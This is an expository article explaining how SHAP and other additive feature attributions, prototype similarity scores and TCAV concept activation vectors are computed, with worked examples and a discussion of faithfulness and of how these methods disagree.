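# Additive feature attributions, prototype similarity and TCAV scores: how each is computed and where they disagree

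## What the three metrics are computed from

Researchers use SHAP values, prototype similarity scores and TCAV scores to explain the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier returns only a score for each class, so a user can see that "zebra" scored higher than "horse" but not what in the photograph made the difference. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features of the input. Prototype similarity measures how close an input lies to a stored example. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures whether moving towards a human concept, such as "striped", raises the model's score for a class. All three use quantities that the model produces, or that software can read from it, while it processes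 an input.

### One image through a classifier

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier, here trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A picture of a zebra enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through a long series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights fixed during training, and outputs a new set. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the shapes of these outputs. The grid gets coarser while the number of values at each position grows, from 28 by 28 positions with 512 values each, to 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally to 7 by 7 with 2,048.

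A layer's *activation* is the set of values it produces for one input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures an activation as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, the third runs through the channels (the detectors that the network applies at every position), and each cell holds how strongly one neuron fires. Unrolling the cube into a single list makes calculation easier, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. At the end of ResNet-50, the list has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries.

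The final layer uses that activation to calculate one raw score, the *logit*, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 1 for donkey become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Because of the division, each class's probability depends on all the logits. If the horse logit rose to 5 and the others stayed the same, the probability of zebra would drop to about 27 per cent. This matters for TCAV, which works on logits, because a change that raises the zebra logit may raise the horse logit by more and make zebra less probable.

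The *gradient* lists the rates at which a logit changes as each input value, or each value in an activation, changes by a tiny amount. The gradient of the zebra logit has 150,528 entries with respect to the pixels and 100,352 with respect to the last activation. A positive entry means that a slightly larger value there would raise the logit. These rates hold only near the input where they were computed, because a deep network is not a linear function. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that moving a single pixel may greatly change a saliency map, a picture that colours each pixel by its gradient.

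### Distances and directions

In prototype similarity, two photographs are close if the distance between their activations is small. Each activation is a list of 100,352 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two such points is calculated the same way as in two dimensions. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the zebra photograph's activation were (3, 1), the Pythagorean theorem would put it at a distance of 1 from a stored photograph at (2, 1) and 5 from another at (0, 5).

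A direction is a list with the same number of entries that gives a way to move. Let the gradient of the zebra logit at (3, 1) be (2, −1), and let the direction from "not striped" to "striped" be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is the rate at which the logit rises in the striped direction, so a step of 0.1 raises it by about 0.04. Kim and colleagues call this rate the *conceptual sensitivity* of the class to the concept for that input.

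Distances in such a space can correspond to similarities a person would recognise because training rearranges the inputs so that the final layer can tell the classes apart. Distances between raw pixels mostly don't, since two photographs of the same zebra can differ at nearly every pixel if one is shifted a little to the left. Alain and Bengio measured how far this rearrangement had got at each stage of ResNet-50 by fitting a linear classifier to the averaged channels of each block of layers. The classifier's error on unseen images fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. The later blocks also gave it more numbers to work with, which may account for part of the fall. The training objective doesn't require the intermediate layers to be ordered in this way, so the order is a by-product. It suits the classes in the training data and may not match the way a zoologist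 would group the same animals.

Single entries of an activation are harder to interpret than distances or directions. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) describes the problem of superposition, in which a network may capture more features than it has neurons, so several unrelated features drive the same neuron. The concept "striped" may then have no neuron of its own but still have a direction that combines many neurons.

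### Three questions put to a model

A *derived metric* is a number that an analyst calculates to explain a model, using the model's outputs, activations or gradients and a reference that the analyst chooses. A different reference can give a different number for the same model.

An *additive feature attribution* assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. These numbers and a base value sum to the output. For images, the features are often patches. If the base value is 1.5 and the zebra logit is 6, the body might receive 3.5, the legs 1.5 and the grass −0.5. Contributions are measured relative to a *baseline*, the input or distribution of inputs that represents a feature being absent. A photograph has no natural version with a patch missing, so someone has to choose what replaces the patch. LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model around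 it, uses an average of neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought LIME and five other methods under one additive form and proposed SHAP, whose base value is the model's expected output when none of the features are known.

SHAP divides a model's output among its features using a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). His note *A value for n-person games* starts from three axioms and shows that only one value satisfies them. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this value as what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to models by treating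 features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Prototype similarity measures how close an input is to a stored example. A *prototype* is a stored reference vector, usually tied to a training example or a part of one, and the *similarity score* rises as the input's activation gets closer to it. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program handles a new case by retrieving the most similar old ones. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace combinations of case-based reasoning and neural networks back to 1989. Systems that used retrieved cases to explain a neural network's predictions appeared ten years later, notably from a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology.

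For TCAV, the analyst defines a concept by collecting a *probe set*, for instance thirty pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. The analyst then uses the model's activations on these pictures to find a *concept activation vector*, a direction that separates the striped pictures from the others. A picture's conceptual sensitivity is positive if moving its activations in this direction raises the logit of a given class. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the *TCAV score* is 0.8. The method grew out of the linear classifiers that Alain and Bengio fitted to the layers of ResNet-50. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, since a probe measures one place in the network without changing it. Their probes predicted the model's own classes, but they noted that one could fit a probe to any other label, and Kim and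 colleagues use concepts that were never among the model's classes.

| Metric | What is scored | What the analyst supplies | Part of the model read | Unit | One input or a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive feature attribution | Each feature of an input | A baseline | Outputs; for some methods also gradients | That of the output (logit, probability, price) | One input |
| Prototype similarity | An input, or a part of it, against a stored example | Reference examples, or the number of prototypes that training is to find | Activations | None fixed; a distance, or a score made from one | One input |
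| TCAV score | A concept's effect on a class | A probe set, a layer and inputs of the class | Activations, for the concept direction; gradients, for the sensitivity | A fraction from 0 to 1 | A class |

An additive attribution of 3.5 on a logit scale means 3.5 logits, and one can check that the attributions and the baseline sum to the model's output. Prototype similarity scores have no fixed unit. If one doubles every activation in a layer and halves the weights applied to them, the network makes the same predictions but all distances in that layer double, so scores from two networks do not share a scale. A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which the sensitivity to a concept is positive, regardless of its size. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one could use a measure that keeps the size.

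### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

SHAP values and TCAV scores are *post-hoc* explanations, which an analyst calculates for a finished model without affecting its predictions. Prototype similarity can also be post-hoc, or it can be a step in the model's calculation.

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that turns an image into an activation and measures the squared distance from that activation to each of its prototypes. The logits are weighted sums of these distances, so the network can't make a prediction without them. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class and fixed weights, the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. ProtoPNet, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) in *This Looks Like That*, applies the same principle to parts of images, such as a sparrow's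 head.

In what Keane and Kenny call a twin system, a neural network makes a prediction, for example the price of a house, and a separate program working on the same data explains it. The program extracts from the network some measure of how much each feature counts, uses it to retrieve similar houses, and offers their prices as the explanation. The user sees much the same thing as with a prototype network (this house resembles those), but the retrieved houses had no part in the prediction. Whether they are a good guide to it depends on how well the extracted weights capture what the network does.

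Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail or medical treatment should use inherently interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The usual objection is that this may mean giving up a model that performs well. Kim and colleagues point out that a user may already have such a model and not want to replace it, and Lipton counts it as an advantage of post-hoc methods that they leave predictive performance unchanged. Rudin replies that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

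A second objection, separate from accuracy, is that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give this warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, using the example of attention, a set of weights inside many language models that determine how much each word counts at a given step. Researchers had taken these weights for explanations because they are part of the calculation, but later work cast doubt on that. The same caution applies to prototypes. The design guarantees that a distance enters the calculation, but not that a person looking at the two pictures can tell what made them close.

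### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, and invent a system to show how much the two can differ. The system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a prediction, choosing random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though no highlight has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor users' opinions can measure faithfulness. People who could judge by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

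An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so someone could build a second, simpler model that uses race, matches most of the predictions, and is used to "explain" that a man is likely to be arrested because he is black. The original model never used race. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the field's testing assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's example shows how easily that assumption fails on ordinary data. Telling the two models apart would require data on people whose race and criminal history do not follow the usual correlation, and a data set may contain few of them.

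An explanation simpler than the model can't be perfectly faithful, since one that reproduced the whole calculation would be the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask for which models, tasks or regions of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also takes this view, and adds that a check on an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it.

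Faithfulness and plausibility differ most when a model has learned a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. Suppose that every zebra photograph in a training set came from one agency and carries its watermark. A model may learn to detect the watermark. If it does, a faithful explanation will highlight the corner of the picture where the watermark is, which will look like a mistake. People will find an explanation that highlights the stripes more convincing, even though it is wrong.

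Lipton describes a similar real case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was genuine, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If the model had been used to decide who needs treatment first, it would have given those patients low priority. A faithful attribution for such a patient would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. A doctor would take this for a mistake in the explanation unless she knew how the hospital had treated the people in the data.

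## Additive feature attributions: dividing a prediction among its inputs

An additive feature attribution is itself a small model, with one on/off switch for each feature of the input. Lundberg and Lee write it as

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution of that feature, and φ₀ is the base value. In the zebra example, g gives 6, the model's logit, when the body, the legs and the grass are all present. With only the body present it gives 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, but the network might return something quite different for a body without legs. Its response to one patch usually depends on the others, and the additive form has no term for that.

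Lundberg and Lee want the φ's to have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that g equals the model's output when every feature is present. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. *Consistency* compares two models: if adding feature i raises the second model's output by at least as much as the first's, whichever other features are present, then the feature's attribution must not be lower in the second model. They proved that only one set of φ's has all three properties, and it is the one Shapley's rule gives:

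φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The value function v gives the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when all the features are added one by one in random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for both together.

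*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives a short argument that derives the same formula from Shapley's own axioms. Any game is a sum of simple games, each worth a fixed amount if everyone in a certain group is present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, the members of the group must share that amount equally, because nothing distinguishes them, and everyone else must get zero. Under one of the axioms, a player's share in a sum of games is the sum of their shares in each, so adding up the shares from the simple games gives each player's share in the original game.

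### What it means for a feature to be absent

The proof takes v as given, so it does not help the analyst choose what to feed the model in place of the missing values. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for one fixed way of turning switches into inputs. A different way gives a different v, and the theorem then yields different attributions.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Features x₁ and x₂ record the same fair coin flip, so they are always both 0 or both 1. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, so for the input (1, 1) it outputs 1.

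One option is to replace the absent features independently of the known ones, by drawing their values from the data as a whole. This is the *interventional* value function. The other is to average only over cases that share the known values, which is the *conditional* (or observational) value function. The two differ in a single entry:

| Features known | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
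| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. The interventional rule replaces x₁ independently of x₂, so x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the average output is 0.5. The conditional rule makes x₁ certain to be 1, which raises the average output to 1. Under the interventional rule, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so the attributions are (0.25, 0.25). Both pairs sum to 0.5, the difference between the output and the base value.

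*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) includes a version with imperfect correlation, in which x₂ matches x₁ with probability p. The conditional attribution of x₂ at (1, 1) is then p/2 − 1/4, so a match rate of 90 per cent gives 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The interventional attribution of x₂ is zero for every p.

A feature the model does not use can receive a nonzero Shapley value, even though a player who contributes nothing receives zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to the value function v. In the conditional column, x₂ contributes because knowing it raises the value from 0.5 to 1.

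### Computing the Shapley value

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and M features have 2ᴹ sets. Twenty features have more than a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. For photographs, analysts therefore group pixels into patches, and even then they usually estimate the sum.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features one at a time in a random order and record how much the output changes at each step. The average change for each feature approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows, with a variance inversely proportional to that number. The changes within one order add up to v(all) − v(none), so attributions averaged over complete orders sum to exactly that difference, even when each one is still inaccurate. The sum is no longer guaranteed to be exact if the analyst draws separate orders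 for each feature, as in the older sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe. The interventional v is itself an average over background examples, so each evaluation of v takes one model run per example. A hundred orders of twenty features with a hundred background examples take about 200,000 runs.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, switches features on and off in many combinations, runs the model on each, and fits g to the results by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four features, a combination has weight 0.25 if one or three features are present and 0.125 if two are, so the nearly empty and nearly full combinations count most. The empty and full combinations have infinite weight, so the software treats them as constraints on g. These constraints make KernelSHAP's attributions sum exactly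 to the output even when it has tried only a fraction of the combinations.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute an exact answer for tree-based models without going through all the sets. The number of steps grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The user can choose an interventional or a path-dependent value function. The path-dependent one follows the input's branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Sarpong and Commey class this as an empirical kind of conditioning, but it can approximate true conditioning poorly. For example, a tree for the coin-flip model splits only on x₁. If only x₂ is known, the algorithm follows both branches and returns 0.5, so x₂ gets zero, as under the interventional rule.

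### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs no sets of features. Its path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, for example a black image, to the real input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The analyst fades the black image into the photograph in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the entries for feature i, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. This follows from the chain rule, by which the output's rate of change along the line is the sum, over all features, of the gradient entry times the feature's total change. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change in the output. In practice, the analyst approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps, so the attributions add up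 to f(x) − f(x′) closely but not exactly, and the analyst can check the difference.

Averaging gradients along the path from baseline to input matters when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with input 1 and baseline 0. The output rises by 0.993 between baseline and input, but the gradient at the input is only 0.034, so a saliency map would show the feature as barely important. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it.

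A curved path between the same two points would give the same total but could divide it differently. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats two interchangeable features alike, a result that Janzing and colleagues restate from earlier work. Integrated Gradients can still disagree with the Shapley value. For f = x₁ × x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is zero unless both features are present, so Shapley's rule gives each 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, because the output responds twice as strongly to x₂ all along the line. Both results are computed correctly, and both sum to 1.

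The baseline can matter more than the path. For the model x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey get attributions of (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because x₁ already has its final value there. Similarly, if the baseline for an image is black, a purely black pixel gets zero whatever the model does with it, so a zebra's black stripes could never receive credit. Alternatives are a blurred copy of the photograph, the average image (for ImageNet, a uniform grey), or an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. According to the survey, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that a zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs for most features of the same input.

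### LIME

LIME also switches features on and off and fits a linear model, but it weights the combinations by a rule of thumb that favors those close to the original input. It also adds a penalty to keep the fitted model simple. The fitted model doesn't have to match the original model's output, even at the input being explained. In the x₁ × x₂ example, with 0 for an absent feature, equal weights and no penalty, the four combinations give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best linear fit has an intercept of −0.25 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, so it gives 0.75 at the input where the model returns 1. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings can break local accuracy, consistency or both, and that replacing its weights with theirs and dropping the penalty turns it into KernelSHAP.

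The last column of the table gives each method's attributions for the coin-flip model at (1, 1).

| Method | What stands for an absent feature | Sums exactly to the output? | x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, conditional | Cases that share the known values | Yes | 0.25, 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP, interventional | Values drawn from background data | Yes, by constraint | 0.5, 0 |
| TreeSHAP | Background data, or both branches of a split | Yes | 0.5, 0 |
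| Integrated Gradients | A baseline input, here (0, 0) | Yes, apart from the error of finite steps | 1, 0 |
| LIME | A fixed replacement, here 0.5, with no penalty | Not in general | 0.5, 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 1 because it measures change from the output at (0, 0), which is 0, while the Shapley methods measure change from the average output, 0.5. LIME's attributions sum exactly here only because the model is already linear.

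### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages, which are hard to estimate, so they approximated them by treating the features as independent. For the coin flips, the definition gives (0.25, 0.25) and the approximation gives (0.5, 0). Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong. They wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

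The argument for the interventional value function rests on the difference between a feature of a person and the value typed into the model. An applicant's income is correlated with her age, but anyone can enter a different income and leave the age unchanged. The typed values cause the output, and one measures the effect of a cause by setting it and letting the other inputs vary as they usually do. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation this is an intervention, and applying it to a model's inputs gives exactly the interventional value function. It requires no knowledge of how age and income affect each other. Conditioning also mixes in the information that x₂ provides about x₁.

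Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already criticised conditioning on other grounds. They proposed an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature to get zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional values violate this axiom. They also found that these values are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, suppose one conditions on exact matches in a table where no two applicants have the same income to the penny, age in days or any other value. Any one feature then identifies the applicant, so v jumps to the final output as soon as the first feature is added, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Analysts can reduce this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution or training a second model to fill in missing values, but the explanation then also depends on that assumption or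 model.

The Dummy axiom does not settle the dispute, though, because insisting on it assumes that the explanation should be about the model alone. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that value functions which use the data distribution easily fail the axiom, and states a version in which a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the distribution depends on it. The distribution of the coin flips does depend on x₂, so this version does not require x₂ to get zero.

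Sundararajan and Najmi also object that, under both value functions, features that a model treats alike can receive different attributions. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the probability of a 2 is p for the first and q for the second. At the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the feature whose value is further from its own average moves the sum further from its average.

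The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. Computing the value of x₁ alone requires the output at (1, 0), but the coins never land that way. Suppose a second model agrees with the first at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) but returns 10 at (1, 0). The two models give identical outputs on real data. Yet the second model's interventional attributions at (1, 1) are 2.75 and −2.25, and they are this large only because of its output at (1, 0). Conditioning still gives (0.25, 0.25).

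The drawback of that stability is that conditional values cannot distinguish models that agree on every case in the data. A model that returns x₁, one that returns x₂ and one that returns their average all get (0.25, 0.25), while interventional values distinguish them. The difference matters for Rudin's two models of rearrest, because interventional values would give race zero in the model that never uses it, and conditional values could give it a share.

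Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the use. They fitted a linear model to data on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so interventional values gave it zero, whereas conditional values gave it part of the credit for the features it correlates with. That is a mistake if the goal is to explain the model, but it may help someone check whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute through its correlates, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too.

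Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments, each in a setting where they expected one of the rules to do well. In the first, a model predicted loan defaults, and they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their averages one after another, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test nearly favours that ranking by construction, because interventional values measure the effect of setting one feature and leaving the others alone. A real applicant who raises her income will probably change several other entries too. In the second experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of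 the 40 true genes. Another remedy is to fit a less sparse model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so that interventional values do the same.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, apply the same model, which returns x₁, in two settings. In a court, x₁ is whether the convict has offended before and x₂ is race; in a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. They want race to get zero, since the model does not use it, but want obesity to get some credit, since losing weight could bring the heart rate down. They therefore split each conditional value into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. For the coin flips, x₁ gets 0.25 directly and x₂ gets 0.25 through x₁. The direct parts sum to only 0.25, whereas the interventional values sum to 0.5, so the direct parts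 alone no longer fully account for the output. Crediting obesity in the hospital also requires more than a correlation, because weight loss helps only if obesity is a cause of the high heart rate. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal knowledge would be better, but use conditional values because that knowledge is seldom available.

The case for interventional values seems stronger when the goal is to explain what a particular model computes, as long as someone checks how the model behaves on the odd inputs they involve. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question a source of controversy.

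### What an attribution says about changing the input

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a problem that remains even when the features are independent and the two value functions agree. Their example is a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages zero. The expected product is zero until every feature is known, so every feature gets the same share of the output. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only one per cent. The equal attributions don't show which change would affect the prediction more.

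One fair reply is that a Shapley value divides credit and was never a measure of sensitivity. But people do read it as one, and Sarpong and Commey list "increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units" among the misreadings in published work. Another reply is to give credit to pairs of features. The Shapley–Taylor index can assign the whole output of the two-feature product to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. This describes the model better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Kumar and colleagues count the two value functions as a further problem for Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues answer that each is meaningful when it suits the use.

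Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result. As Sarpong and Commey summarise it, no attribution method can combine completeness, linearity (adding two models adds their attributions) and a faithfulness criterion. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and so are Shapley values with a fixed interventional value function.

The tension appears even with a single feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and compare the models f(x) = x and h(x) = 4x − 3x². Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for each. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers h. A user therefore cannot tell from a complete method's attribution which of the two models she has. With more features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. But if the method is also linear, and a feature gets zero attribution from any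 function that does not contain it, the same problem arises for every model that is a sum of separate functions of its features.

The conflict arises only if the class of candidate models is rich enough to contain both f and h, as neural networks certainly are. If the only candidates were straight lines, an attribution of 1 would determine the direction in which the output changes. The conflict also concerns only the use of attributions to predict what happens when the input changes. For dividing up the difference between an output and a baseline, 1 is the right answer for both models. A user who wants to know what a small change would do can make the change and run the model again.

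### Disagreement between methods

Users often meet these problems first as two explanations that don't match. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

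Sarpong and Commey think such figures reveal little about the models. Two methods with different baselines or value functions compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. Before treating a disagreement as real, Sarpong and Commey would check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare baselines and value functions, and then rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the gap is estimation error. These checks are sensible, but they don't tell the user which of several well-defined numbers answers her question. Sarpong and Commey also think the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes disagreement unavoidable. The theorem shows only that every method must give something up, and two methods could give up the same thing and agree. Agreement would not prove much either, since methods with the same black baseline will all miss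 the zebra's black stripes. To find out which attribution is right, researchers need a model whose workings they already know, such as one they have trained to rely on a planted signal.

People can also manipulate attributions by altering an input or training a model so that the explanation changes a great deal while the predictions hardly change.

### Language and video-language models

Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of computation in very large models, and it is unclear whether the features should be word fragments, words, passages or whole documents. One can also divide an output among human concepts instead of parts of the input. Their survey hardly covers the most recent work, because the literature search ended in April 2025 and had a planned cut-off of 2024 for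 publications.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A VIDEO IS NOT WORTH A THOUSAND WORDS*, applied Shapley values to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a feature. To remove a frame, they set all its values to zero, and to remove a word, they replaced it with blank space. The output they explained was the logit of the correct answer. They estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 combinations of features per question. For the model that took 180 frames, this is fewer than 28 complete orderings of the features, so the estimates for single frames are probably rough.

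They added up the absolute values for the video, the question and the answer options. A balanced split would be a third each, and they report that video fell short of that in every model except VideoLLaMA3, although InternVideo reached 34 per cent on two of the four data sets. But on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, VideoLLaMA3's split was 30 per cent for video, 14 for the question and 56 for the answer options. Video counted for even less per feature, as a single frame had about a third of the weight of a single word in the question.

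Pollard and Wray also measured accuracy after removing each part entirely, and the two measurements do not always agree. For LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, the video and the question each contributed 15 per cent. Removing the video reduced accuracy from 72 to 46 per cent, while removing the question raised it by 4 points, or two answers in a sample of 50 questions. This may be partly because the shares add up absolute values, so a frame that pushes the logit the wrong way counts as much as one that helps, and estimation errors never cancel out. Accuracy changes only when a different option scores highest.

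The tests may have increased the models' reliance on text. When Pollard and Wray raised the number of answer options from 5 to 20, the video and the question contributed more and the answers contributed less. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may rely on these inputs in different proportions.

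## Concept activation vectors: turning examples into a direction

An additive attribution can give the zebra's flank a high score without showing whether its stripes, colour or outline raised the logit. TCAV tests the effect of stripes separately, but the reliability of its result depends on how well the concept activation vector represents stripes.

### Building the vector

Suppose an analyst has sixty pictures of striped things and sixty random photographs. That may be more striped pictures than the analyst needs, since Kim and colleagues show that about thirty pictures from a search engine can be enough. Many analysts use Broden, a collection of images with concept labels. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that Broden has an average of about 50 examples per concept, and point out that random photographs take almost no effort to collect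 by comparison.

The model processes all 120 pictures, and the software records their activations at a layer that the analyst has chosen. At the end of ResNet-50 this gives 120 lists of 100,352 numbers. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of an activation a by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant:

v · a + b

A positive result means "striped" and a negative one means "not striped". The points where the result is zero form the boundary between the two groups. With two numbers per activation, the boundary is a line. With more, it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane. The weights v form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, called its *normal*, which points to the striped side. Scaling v to length 1 gives the concept activation vector (CAV).

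Using a CAV to sort pictures that were not used to fit it can show whether it represents more than its labelled concept. Kim and colleagues rank the pictures by their *cosine similarity* to the CAV, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. When they ranked striped pictures with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. When they ranked pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties.

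### What the classifier's accuracy shows

In a space of 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 120 points into any two groups, so even two random sets of photographs will yield a vector, as Kim and colleagues warn. The analyst therefore tests the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues did this in *FastCAV* (2025) for 48 texture concepts from Broden and found an average held-out accuracy of 98 per cent at the end of ResNet-50. They recommend at least sixty examples per concept.

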